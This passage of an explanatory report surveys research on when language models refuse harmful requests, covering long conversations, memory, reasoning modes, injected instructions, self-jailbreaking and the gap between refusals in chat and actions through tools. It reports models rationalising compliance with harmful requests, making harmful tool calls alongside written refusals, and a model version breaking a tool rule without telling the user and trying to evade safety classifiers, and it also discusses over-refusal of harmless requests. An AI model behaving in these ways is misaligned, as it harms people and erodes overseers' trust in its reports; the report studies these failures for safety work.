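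OpenAI announced further gains in May 2026. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. These percentages measure how much more often the model gave the response OpenAI intended in simulated high-risk conversations where the danger became clear only over time. They are not changes in the refusal rate, because the intended response might be a refusal but could also be an attempt to calm the user or suggest something safer. They also do not describe ordinary use.

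OpenAI gave no starting rates, but if the share of intended responses grew by half, it started at 66.7% at most, since it could not end above 100%. If OpenAI meant 50 percentage points, the share started at 50% at most. Either way, before the update the model missed the intended response in at least a third of these self-harm cases, although OpenAI had earlier estimated over 95% reliability on a different set of conversations. The two figures can both be right, because each depends on how difficult the chosen conversations are.

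A later model upgrade reversed part of the progress on a related test. In simulated long conversations about self-harm, 83.9% of messages from GPT-5.5 Instant complied with OpenAI's policy, and a June 2026 update raised this to 96.7%. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reported 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the more capable model that replaced it for some paying users, which meant the share of messages that broke the policy had tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI had built the simulation around cases that existing models handled badly, and it did not see an increase in undesirable responses when it tested the model with live users. The drop still matters to anyone relying on an unplanned protection, because it occurred in a behaviour that OpenAI was deliberately training and measuring.

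In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the model gave a harmless response to 99.3% of single messages that posed a potential risk of suicide or self-harm, but it behaved appropriately in only 69% of multi-turn conversations on the subject. The conversation score is stricter because the model has to behave appropriately throughout. If each reply were appropriate with probability p, independently of the others, a conversation of n replies would pass with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.993, a conversation of ten replies would pass about 93% of the time, without any change in the model's behaviour. The pass rate would fall to 69% only after more than 50 replies.

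Strict grading could therefore explain part of the gap. The two tests also use different criteria, so the 30-point difference does not measure a decline. The conversation score rose to 90% with the standing instructions that Anthropic adds on its own chat site. A developer who builds on the model directly has to supply similar instructions to get similar protection.

### The barrier that short windows once provided

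Early chat models could take in only a few thousand tokens, which prevented some misuse. For example, a model could not analyse a collection of stolen documents in one go if it was too large for the context window. In the formula for harmful completion, c was zero for any task that needed more text at once than the window could hold, whatever the refusal rate. Any safety benefit was accidental, because the limit came from the cost and difficulty of processing long text.

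Researchers at Anthropic found in 2024 that filling a long prompt with many examples could weaken a model's refusals, a risk that Fu and colleagues also note. Short context windows had left little room for such examples, but developers removed this barrier when they lengthened the windows to make models more useful.

Short windows also had a safety drawback. Once a conversation outgrew the window, its oldest messages dropped out, and an early sign that the user was in danger could disappear with them. A longer window can keep that sign in the context, but this helps only if the model has learned to connect it with a later request.

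Part of the old barrier remains because models perform poorly long before their windows are full. In the December 2025 study of agents, models with windows of one to two million tokens lost more than half their performance on both harmless and harmful tasks by 100,000 tokens. On the much easier task of recalling facts, Eliav found that Sonnet 5 was 85–97% accurate at 256,000 tokens, depending on how the text was formatted, but only 67–87% at 512,000. As developers improve performance at these lengths, they will also make long harmful tasks more feasible.

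### Memory across conversations

Starting a new chat used to clear earlier pressure and warnings from the model's context. Memory features now carry information from one conversation to the next.

OpenAI now uses such a feature for safety. When a conversation contains signs of serious risk, a model trained for this task writes short factual notes, called safety summaries, which ChatGPT can use for a limited time in later conversations. OpenAI reported that safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant in tests spanning several conversations improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the summaries. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a safeguard that also combines warning signs from several conversations. It reports gains for the model in conversations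 where typically no single message reveals the user's intent.

Memory that developers add for convenience could make models less safe. Eliav cites a 2026 study by Jain and colleagues, with 38 real users, in which models agreed more with a user's earlier views as conversation and memory built up. Eliav also cites Prasad, who ran 80,433 trials and found that conversation length reliably affected this kind of agreement only in smaller models. Length mattered much less than whether the earlier text leaned towards agreement or correction. Both studies measured agreement, not refusal, but they suggest that developers testing a memory feature should vary the memory's contents as well as its size.

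## Does reasoning before answering make a model safer?

Reasoning before answering makes some models harder to attack, mainly when the model has a clear rule to apply. On ordinary harmful requests, the effect is usually small, and whether reasoning helps or hurts depends on the model, the requests and how researchers judge the answers.

Developers introduced reasoning modes to improve performance on maths, code and other multi-step problems, so any safety benefit was at first unintended. Some have since trained models to reason about safety policies, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. That makes it harder to tell how much of a reasoning model's safety comes from reasoning and how much from the extra training.

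### Attacks that fail when the model reasons for longer

The best evidence that reasoning makes a model safer comes from two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how much computation the models spent on reasoning and measured how often attacks succeeded. They did not train the models against these attacks and, in the text experiments, gave them no special defensive prompt. They only asked for more reasoning, as a user might to get a better answer to a maths problem.

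Many of the tasks were deliberately artificial. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while an attacker controlled a passage it had been told to ignore. The attacker succeeded if the model gave a particular wrong answer, such as 42. For any fixed amount of attacker effort, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned more. The same happened in most settings when the attacker planted instructions in a web page the model was reading.

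At the lowest levels of reasoning, the trend sometimes ran the other way. When the attacker wanted the model to output seven times the correct answer, the attack failed at the lowest setting, probably because the model had too little computation to follow the attacker's pattern. The attack worked with a little more reasoning and failed again with much more. An operator could therefore remove the initial protection by raising the reasoning setting slightly.

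OpenAI also had forty people try to make o1-preview break its policies on erotic content, illicit behaviour, extremism and self-harm. The testers did not know which of five reasoning levels the model was using. They collected 20 successful prompts at each level, and the researchers then tried those prompts at the other levels.

| Reasoning level | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
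| Success rate of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |

Attackers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest reasoning level as at the lowest, though results at the middle levels are hard to tell apart. On prompts found elsewhere, nearly all the improvement came by level 3, and about one in five prompts still worked at level 5.

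### Why a clear rule matters

The results were mixed when the models had to judge realistic harmful requests. Zaremba and colleagues combined 60 forbidden requests with 35 known attack techniques and scored each model on the worst tenth of its answers. Scores improved almost steadily as the models reasoned more. But when an automated attacker could reword the requests freely, it usually succeeded within a few attempts, no matter how much the models reasoned.

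They blame much of this on the grader, which compared each answer with the original harmful request. Many of the requests sought information that also has legitimate uses. Once the attacker removed the harmful purpose from the wording, a helpful answer might no longer break OpenAI's policy, yet the grader could still count it as a success for the attacker. The flat result therefore reflects the unclear boundary between harmful and acceptable requests, as well as any weakness in the model. That boundary is also unclear outside the laboratory, where a user's purpose isn't visible to the model.

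A model can respond safely under attack only if it can separate instructions from the other text in its context, safety rules exist, and it knows those rules and can apply them to cases unlike those in its training. The OpenAI experiments show that extra reasoning helps a model apply the rules to such cases, but not that it helps with the other conditions. The researchers compare the model to a judge, who can apply a law more reliably with more time but cannot use that time to fix a badly written law.

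Developers can now often choose how much a model reasons. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 four effort levels, from low to max, and an adaptive mode in which the model adjusts its reasoning to the task. At the default level, high, it reasons before answering most requests, and changing the level can make it do so more or less often. In an audit published in February 2026, Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 complied with harmful requests more often when extended thinking, its name for the reasoning mode, was off or when effort was low. A developer who lowers the effort to save money may therefore also make the model refuse fewer harmful requests.

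### What extra reasoning cannot supply

In open models, longer reasoning also seems to help more with following clear rules than with refusing harmful requests. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested 12 open models with reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. They cut off reasoning at the budget and prompted models that stopped early to continue. When prompts explicitly told the models to ignore planted instructions, QwQ-32B did so about 35% of the time with the smallest budget and about 75% with the largest. For plain harmful requests, the prompts contained no comparable rule, and refusal rates hardly changed. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of these requests at every budget.

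Those figures cover only the final answer. When Wu and colleagues searched the reasoning trace for unsafe content, longer reasoning looked less safe. For a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the share of traces free of planted instructions fell from about 90% with the smallest reasoning budget to below 20% with the largest. On harmful requests, the corresponding score fell by 20–40% across the models.

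Part of the explanation is simple probability. If each token of the trace has at least a probability p of being unsafe, given what came before, then the chance of at least one unsafe token in a trace of L tokens is at least

1 − (1 − p)ᴸ.

If each token in a reasoning trace had an independent one in 10,000 chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful token would be about 1% over 100 tokens and about 80% over 16,000. The risk isn't constant in real traces, since a model that has settled on refusing may write nothing harmful however long it continues. Still, a longer trace gives the model more chances to write something harmful.

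How much this matters depends on who can read the trace and what they want. Someone who asks a harmful question might find in the trace what the answer withholds. An attacker who plants instructions in a document usually wants the model to act on them, so a trace that merely repeats them may do no damage. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commonly hide the full trace from users, while open models expose it. Hiding it doesn't remove the risk if the model can call tools while it reasons, because it may then act before it has written any final answer. (The same text can help people oversee a model, which is a separate question from whether it refuses.)

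The benefit of extra reasoning also seems to depend on the model already having some robustness. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) studied models that take in images as well as text. RICH stands for "Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis", the idea that extra computation helps more when training has already prepared a model for material like the attacked input.

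In one experiment, three versions of a model were told to describe a picture and ignore any text in it, while an attacker altered the pixels to make the model repeat an insult. The instruction to ignore text made the attack much harder against the version with the most training on altered images, made little difference for the version with moderate training, and made the attack easier against the version with no such training.

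They found a similar pattern with longer reasoning. InternVL 3.5, a reasoning model, gained little from extra computation until the researchers hardened the part that processes images, because more reasoning could not help much when the model had misread the picture. One altered photograph showed a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. The hardened model's reasoning mentioned the snout 28 times. The original model's reasoning mentioned it four times, described it as absent and ended in the wrong answer.

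These experiments did not test refusals of harmful text, so they support the hypothesis for such refusals only by analogy. The analogy is reasonable because a model must understand a situation to apply a safety rule to it. If the hypothesis holds for refusals too, the models with the weakest safety training would gain the least from a reasoning mode.

### The same model with reasoning on and off

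Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, allows a more direct test because users can switch reasoning on or off without changing the weights. The published comparisons have produced conflicting results, even for models of the same size.

Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, found that all three Qwen3 models they compared gave more harmful answers with reasoning on. The share of harmful answers rose from 35.4% to 41.4% for the model with 8 billion parameters, from 32.3% to 35.6% for the one with 14 billion and from 30.9% to 41.5% for the one with 32 billion. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRBench*, found that reasoning made the smallest and largest Qwen3 models riskier but the mid-sized ones safer. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* reports almost no effect in four models.

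| Comparison | Harmful requests | Main judge | Effect of turning reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues | 2,000, from a set that includes adversarial wording | Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier | More harmful answers from Qwen3-8B, 14B and 32B |
| Gao and colleagues | 1,128, balanced by topic and severity | GPT-4o | Safer answers from mid-sized Qwen3 models, riskier ones from the 0.6B and 235B |
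| *You Shouldn't Have Asked* | 200 direct requests | GPT-5.5 | Non-compliance changed by 1.5 points at most in Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 |

Sample size explains some of the disagreement. With 200 requests, a change of 1.5 percentage points is three responses, and each rate has a margin of error of roughly five to seven points. Using the same requests in both modes makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but a test of this size could still miss the rises of three to six points that Mao and colleagues found in the two smaller models. Their sample of 2,000 gives a margin of error of about two points on each rate.

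The small test also does not refute Anthropic's finding about Opus 4.6. The model declined 85.5% of the direct requests without reasoning and 85.0% with it, a difference of one response, but Anthropic's audit covered more varied situations, and the effect may appear only in those. The rates changed more within some subjects. With reasoning on, Opus 4.6 declined fewer of the 10 requests about elections (70% instead of 90%) and more of the 13 about defamation (100% instead of 92%), but with so few requests, these shifts could be chance.

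The choice of test affects the results much more than turning reasoning on or off. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B gave at least partial help with 32% of the requests in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* and harmful answers to 41.4% of those used by Mao and colleagues. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) deliberately used harder requests in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, and the same model complied with 86.9% of them. The highest and lowest figures differ by about 55 points, whereas turning reasoning on changed the result by no more than 11 points in any Qwen3 comparison with published percentages. A finding such as "reasoning raises harmful answers by six points" therefore means little unless the test is named.

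The judging methods also measure different things. Llama Guard classifies an answer as safe or unsafe. Gao and colleagues had GPT-4o grade how risky each answer was and how easily someone could act on it, and they counted explicit refusals by searching for set phrases. If reasoning leads a model to give harmful information with more warnings or less practical detail, a graded scale may show an improvement where a yes-or-no classifier shows none.

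It can also be unclear whether a request deserves a refusal. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) describes a user asking Qwen3-4B for a strategy for buying GameStop shares with borrowed money that multiplies profits tenfold and ignores the risks. The model refused with reasoning off but started to work out a strategy with reasoning on. The paper treats this as compliance with a malicious request, but a frank answer about the trade's dangers might serve the user better than a refusal.

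Gao and colleagues favour model size as the explanation. They argue that the smallest model is too weak to use reasoning for safety, while the largest tends to treat harmful requests as legitimate and is able to answer them well. With reasoning on, about 80% of the 235B model's answers contained no explicit refusal, compared with about 30% for the 30B model. The larger model's answers were also much easier to act on, so it was worse on both factors in the formula H = (1 − R) × c. But the pattern could also come from differences in how the models were trained. The 8B model, for example, learned to reason by imitating the 235B model and did not go through the same reinforcement learning.

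Reasoning may make models less safe under attack. Yang (2025), in *The Cost of Thinking*, compared nine models on two sets of harmful requests and found that attacks almost always succeeded more often in reasoning mode. Successful attacks tended to involve very long reasoning and appeals to an educational purpose. This seems to contradict the OpenAI results, in which more reasoning usually helped against attacks. However, the OpenAI models had clearer rules to follow in most of those tasks, and the experiments varied the amount of reasoning without ever turning it off.

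### How early a model settles on refusing

If reasoning helped a model weigh a request, its final decision to answer or refuse should often depend on what it wrote while reasoning. Ri and colleagues tested this in four open models, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They gave the models harmful and harmless requests and used the votes of four safety classifiers to determine whether each final answer was a refusal.

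The researchers recorded the model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning trace. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read this state, to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. They measured the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen refusal above a randomly chosen compliance, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.95, even when harmful and harmless requests were scored separately. Their yes-or-no predictions were right 76–88% of the time, averaged over refusals and compliances.

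The first word itself predicted almost nothing, so the information was in the internal state and not in the wording. That information became much easier to read towards the end of the user's prompt, before the model had written any reasoning.

A successful prediction doesn't prove that the reasoning was useless. Many requests are so clearly harmful or harmless that the outcome was never in doubt, and a good judge would be just as predictable on them. Ri and colleagues therefore ran a resampling test. For each request they generated eight traces, cut each one at several points and produced eight final answers from every cut. If q is the share of those answers that refuse, the measure

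4q(1 − q)

is 0 when all eight agree and 1 when they split evenly. Fair coin flips would average 0.875 with eight answers. After only 20% of the trace, the measure was already below 0.2 on average in every model, which is about what a 95–5 split would give. It fell further as the trace grew.

This measure would miss a case where all eight answers agree at the 20% mark and then all agree on the opposite later. A test of individual sentences partly fills this gap. Three frontier models labelled each sentence of the reasoning as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or neither, and between 15% and 34% of traces switched sides at least once. The researchers then generated 100 answers from just before each switch and 100 from just after. Between 71% and 92% of switches had no statistically significant effect on whether the model refused, and about three-quarters of all switches came when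 at least 95% of answers already went one way. A trace can therefore look like careful deliberation when the outcome is practically fixed. The switches that did have a significant effect nearly always moved the outcome in the direction the text suggested, so real deliberation does occur, but rarely.

The last experiment compared reasoning with no reasoning, using the majority outcome of 32 answers per request in each mode. Between 70% and 97% of requests had the same outcome in both modes. Reasoning did not make any model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B, Olmo and Phi tended to comply more with both kinds, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both.

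Only better judgement lowers both harmful compliance and over-refusal, and reasoning did not lower both for any of the four. Methods meant to improve safety through reasoning also failed to lower both. ThinkSafe, for example, cut Qwen3-8B's compliance with harmful requests from 86.9% to 30.9% but raised its refusal of harmless requests from 6.0% to 44.6%.

All four models are small by current standards, so larger models may make better use of their reasoning. There is also evidence that the trace matters more than these averages suggest. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, took 1,946 clearly harmful and borderline requests, generated five traces for each and then five answers from each trace. In all four models tested, answers from the same trace agreed with one another much more than answers from different traces, which indicates that the decision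 whether to refuse was not made entirely before the reasoning. For GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was almost fully determined once the trace was complete.

They next looked at requests where different reasoning traces led to opposite outcomes, and regenerated the rest of the reasoning after each sentence. In a small Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often determined whether the model complied. In one case, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00, on a scale from 0 to 1, over 15 runs each. The openings had much the same effect on another model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which suggests that both models inherited this behavior from it. The effect resembles that seen in the base model whose refusals depended on which version of "Okay" began its reply. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was determined more gradually over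 the course of the reasoning.

The two sets of results are compatible. Ri and colleagues averaged over many requests, most of which had a predictable outcome, while Yamaguchi and colleagues traced the decision only on requests that could go either way. On those requests, the reasoning matters, although its opening may largely determine the decision. The difference between the two models may come from training. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B to reason about its safety policies, whereas the distilled model has no documented safety training of its own. If training is the cause, a reasoning mode lets a model deliberate about safety but doesn't teach it to do so, though two models are too few to establish this.

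### Models that talk themselves out of refusing

Training a model to reason can make it stop refusing many harmful requests, even when the training data are harmless. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) compared safety-trained models with versions trained further on maths, code or similar problems. On 313 harmful requests, the original models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time and the reasoning versions 60–95% of the time. The judge used a five-point scale with a low threshold for harm, and the researchers fixed the reasoning at 500 tokens. These choices might affect the exact rates, but they are unlikely to account for such a large change.

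In one example, a user asked for a plan to steal customers' credit card details from a shop. The model's reasoning identified this as a serious crime, but then suggested that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, which the user had not claimed. The model then produced a plan. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking because the model itself produces the excuse for ignoring its safety training, whereas in an ordinary jailbreak a user persuades it to do so. The common excuses did not appear in the training data of s1.1, one of the affected model series, which was trained on only about 1,000 reasoning examples.

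The models Yong and Bach tested could still recognise harm. In more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases, the model noted in its reasoning trace that the request was harmful or illegal, and when asked directly, the models classified 95–99% of the requests as unsafe. Testing whether a model can recognise harm would therefore not have revealed the problem.

Mao and colleagues found that the same pattern was the main cause of failure in the models they studied. In DeepSeek-R1, 93.7% of unsafe answers followed reasoning that had first identified the risk. Across five models, the models usually justified answering on the grounds that a warning would make the answer acceptable (57–59% of cases). In another 37–41%, they reinterpreted the request as innocent.

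Whether the excuses cause the harmful answers is less certain. Ri and colleagues would expect many of them to be rationalisations that a model writes after the outcome is fixed. Yong and Bach offer some causal evidence from one model, s1.1-7B. Its reasoning training had made it more inclined to comply before it wrote anything, which fits the view that the outcome forms early. But sentences containing an excuse also coincided with a drop in the model's internal signal for harmfulness, and when they strengthened that signal just after the excuse, the answers became less harmful. The training may create a tendency to comply, and the excuse may then remove any remaining resistance.

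The repair can require only a small change to training. Adding as few as 50 examples of safety reasoning to the training of s1.1-7B raised its refusal rate above 95% on the safety tests and preserved its reasoning performance. Mao and colleagues rewrote only the faulty steps in a model's reasoning and trained it on the corrected traces. On one test, this cut Qwen3-32B's harmful answers from 48.2% to 7.3%, while its score on a difficult maths competition stayed at about 82%. Their main tests covered harmful answers and problem solving but not over-refusal, which usually increased when the methods examined by Ri and colleagues made models safer.

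### OpenAI's routing of sensitive conversations

OpenAI has deliberately used reasoning models as a safeguard. In September 2025, it announced that ChatGPT would start sending some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had chosen. It said its reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and resisted adversarial prompts better, partly because it had trained them to reason about those guidelines.

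The arrangement lasted about a month in that form. In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, its faster chat model, to recognise and respond better to distress, and started sending the sensitive parts of conversations to it instead of a reasoning model. If the update worked as intended, OpenAI replaced a protection that came with slow reasoning by training the behaviour directly into a faster model. Neither change isolates the effect of reasoning, because each moved users to a different model with different training.

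## Why do models refuse in conversation what they will do through tools?

The best current explanation is that a model with tools still recognises a harmful request but has a higher threshold for refusing it than in conversation. The threshold may be higher partly because developers have aimed most safety training at what models write to users, but no study has yet traced the difference to a particular stage of training.

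### Messages and tool calls

Suppose a user asks an assistant to add a dentist appointment to a calendar. The developer has given the model a description of a function for adding events, with blanks for a title, a date and a time. The model writes a tool call, which is a short structured line that names the function and fills in the blanks. Software around the model reads this line, adds the appointment and returns a confirmation as text. The model then writes a reply confirming this to the user.

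A model with tools writes both messages for a person to read and calls for a program to run. It can refuse in a message and still make the harmful call in the same turn, or it can make no call and write a harmful answer from what it already knows. A test that checks only the messages or only the calls therefore misses the harm in the other.

### From conversation to action

In a September 2026 study, Rodríguez and colleagues compared eight open-weight models' refusals in conversation with their refusals when using tools. They took harmful tasks from AgentHarm, kept the wording of each task the same, and changed only the instructions and tools around it.

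The experiment had five versions. In plain conversation, the model was an ordinary assistant with no tools and had to answer in English prose. The agent wording version described the model as an autonomous assistant with tools but supplied none. Two more versions supplied the tools but still required a prose answer, and they differed only in whether the standing instructions urged the model to use a tool whenever it could. In the final version, the model had the tools and the request told it to use them to carry out the task. The tools were seven general ones, such as email and web search, plus the specific functions the task needed. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model refused.

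| Model | Plain conversation | Agent wording, no tools | Tools supplied | Tools supplied, with urging | Told to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 74.4% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 64.2% | 60.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 53.5% | 45.4% |
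| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 85.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 79.1% | 67.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 82.6% | 79.4% |

Describing the model as an agent made little difference to refusals. The largest changes were increases of about eight points, in Ministral-3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B. Supplying the tools lowered refusals in all eight models, by 6.4 to 38.9 points, even though nothing urged the models to use them and the request still asked for a written answer. The full change from conversation to action lowered refusals by between 15.5 points, in Gemma-4-12B, and 84.4 points, in Llama-3.1-8B.

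The supplied tools always included the ones the harmful task needed, so the study doesn't show whether connecting an unrelated tool, such as a calculator, would also lower refusals.

A model's refusal rate in conversation was a poor predictor of its refusal rate with tools. Qwen3-32B and Gemma-4-31B were about two percentage points apart in conversation, but when told to act, Gemma refused more than twice as often as Qwen. A developer choosing between them from a chat test would have had no reason to expect this difference.

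The conversational figures probably overstate how much protection the models lost. AgentHarm's tasks require actions, so a model without tools may decline because it cannot act rather than because the task is harmful. Rodríguez and colleagues did not count answers that only pointed out the missing tools as refusals, but they did count refusals that gave no reason. Those unexplained refusals make up about 65 points of Llama-3.1-8B's 94% refusal rate in conversation, so the drop in refusals on grounds of harm could be much smaller than 84 points. By the same count, the eight models declined between 23% and 61% of the harmless versions of the tasks in conversation, so some of the refusals that disappeared when the models had tools may have been over-refusals.

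This can't account for the whole effect, because GPT-OSS-20B cited harm in nearly all its conversational refusals, and its refusal rate still fell by 20 points when it was told to act.

The main experiment checked only whether a single reply contained the relevant call. In a separate test, the models worked through the tasks over several turns, and their refusal rates differed from the single-reply rates by 6.3 points on average, in no consistent direction. Whether a model completed the task after a harmful call depended on its competence. Gemma-4-31B met every criterion of the task in 59.4% of cases and Llama-3.1-8B in only 5.9%. The model with the steepest fall in refusals was also the worst at finishing the tasks, another case in which a model's inability limited the harm it could do.

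### Recognising harm without refusing

A model might comply through tools because it no longer registers the harm. To test this, Rodríguez and colleagues recorded each model's internal state, x, just before it wrote its first token. They averaged the states for harmful requests and for harmless ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction, r. Projecting a request's state onto that direction gives a single number,

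h = x · r,

which is higher for requests that the model represents as more harmful.

The models still encoded whether a request was harmful when they had tools. A direction learned only from conversations also separated harmful from harmless requests in the tool setting, with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.91 across the eight models (0.5 is chance).

What differed was how high h had to be before the model refused. In a simplified picture, the model refuses in conversation when h is above some threshold a, and with tools when h is above a higher threshold b. The requests that it refuses in conversation but carries out with tools are then those with

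a < h ≤ b.

In five of the eight models, the threshold for refusing in conversation (a) was below the perceived harmfulness (h) of every harmful request in the test, which fits their very high refusal rates in conversation. In all eight, the threshold for refusing through tools (b) fell within the range of h for the harmful requests, so the models refused the requests that looked worst and accepted those that looked milder. Among the third of requests with the lowest h, refusal rates in the two settings differed by 43 to 98 percentage points.

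The difference in refusals remained when the researchers compared requests with the same h, so it can't be only that tools make requests look less harmful. For the same request, h was usually lower when the model had tools, but this shift along the harm direction was no larger than the shifts along randomly chosen directions. Supplying tools therefore seems to move the model's internal state in general.

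Models may even rely on partly different neurons in the two settings. The researchers switched off groups of neurons that contributed to h in the seven models other than GPT-OSS-20B, which has a more complicated architecture. In each setting, h depended more on neurons selected for their role in that setting than on neurons selected from the other. If refusal in conversation depends partly on neurons that matter less when the model has tools, training refusal in one setting may not fully train it in the other.

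Rodríguez and colleagues did not compare models from different stages of training, so they can't say what raises the threshold. Training in tool use is a plausible cause, since it rewards models for making calls. Rodríguez and colleagues also turned reasoning off wherever they could. The gap could be smaller with reasoning on, since *SEAM* found that agents working through a screen did far less harm that way.

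A frontier model can also recognise a rule and then break it. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes a near-final version of the model that used a command-line tool to open a website, although its instructions clearly prohibited fetching pages that way. In its reasoning, the model mentioned the rule but eventually tried to justify breaking it. It did not tell the user, and readouts of its internal state suggested some awareness that its actions were "deceptive" or "dishonest". Such behaviour was rare. Anthropic saw attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored.

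This case concerned a rule about tools rather than a harmful request, and Anthropic did not compare it with conversation, so it doesn't show that a higher threshold for refusal was the cause. It does show that a much stronger model than the eight Rodríguez and colleagues examined can recognise a rule without following it.

### Requests refused in chat and acted on with tools

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured how often a model acts on a request that it has itself refused, which a fall in the average refusal rate doesn't reveal. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful. Each request came in three forms: as ordinary chat, with tools, and with both tools and wording meant to pressure the model. Twenty fixed rules defined an unsafe tool call, such as one that leaves a required approval blank or asks for protected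 data.

For each model, they took the requests that it had refused in chat and calculated

D = (refused in chat, but unsafe call with tools) ÷ (refused in chat).

Because D leaves out requests that the model never refused, a model can't score well or badly just by refusing often.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | D, ordinary wording | D, pressuring wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% | 65.7% |
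| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 28.7% | 34.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.3% | 13.2% | 10.7% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% | 9.8% |

The highest figure, 66%, comes from one model when the wording pressured it. With ordinary wording, the models made unsafe calls on 10–52% of the requests they had refused in chat. Pressure added 14 percentage points for Qwen3-14B, six for Mistral-7B and nothing for the other three, so most of the gap between chat and tool use existed without it. No software executed the calls, and some might have failed in a real system.

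False alarms don't explain the gap either, because the rules flagged only 1.4–3.4% of runs with harmless requests. But the study can't separate the effect of the tools from that of the wording, because the chat prompts never mentioned tools, while the prompts for the other two forms named the tools to use. The comparison by Rodríguez and colleagues kept the task the same word for word, so it is better evidence that the tools themselves matter.

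Much of the apparent safety in Command R's low score could be a general reluctance to use tools, which its developer would want to fix. With ordinary wording, the model called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools on just 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama-3.1-70B.

Operators can narrow the gap by adding safety reminders to the standing instructions. Under ordinary wording, D fell from 25% with neutral instructions to 3% with reminders in Gemma-3-27B, and from 37% to 11% in Llama-3.1-70B. The reminders were less effective in Qwen3-14B, where D fell from 63% to 39%, and hardly changed D in Mistral-7B. Instructions that encouraged efficient tool use roughly doubled D in Mistral-7B and Command R, but lowered it in the other three models, by 12 points in Llama-3.1-70B and five in both Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-27B. An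 operator therefore can't predict the effect of such instructions without testing them.

Gupta and colleagues also tried to close the gap by intervening inside the models. They measured a refusal signal, calculated in much the same way as h, and found that it dropped in four of the five models when tools were available. Unsafe calls were more likely when the signal was weaker. Restoring the signal to its chat level eliminated only 13–34% of the unsafe calls in four of the models. It eliminated 90% in Gemma-3-27B, almost always because the model stopped calling tools on those requests. The signal seems to affect whether a model acts much more than how safely it acts, since at least 80% of the remaining calls were still unsafe in every model.

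### Calls that come with a written refusal

A model can also refuse in writing and make a harmful tool call in the same turn. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven open-weight models a single tool that fetches a web page. Each of 296 harmful requests named a relevant page and asked the model to use it. The models made 1,274 calls, and 33.6% of them came with a written refusal. The share ranged from none in Mistral-7B to 46.6% in Mistral-Nemo-12B. Cartagena and Teixeira had reported the same kind of mismatch between text and tool calls in frontier models earlier in 2026.

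Fetching a page does little damage in itself, and a model might reasonably want to see a page before deciding what to do with it, so the answer that follows matters more. For Mistral-Nemo, 46.6% of the harmful calls came with a written refusal, and 86.8% ended in a harmful answer. In at least a third of the calls (46.6 + 86.8 − 100 = 33.4), therefore, the model refused in writing, fetched the page anyway and then gave a harmful answer. A call to a tool that sends money or deletes files could do the damage by itself, but Nawal and colleagues did not test such tools.

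They also scored the answers that models gave without calling the tool. The overall rate of harm is

P(harm) = P(call) × P(harm | call) + P(no call) × P(harm | no call).

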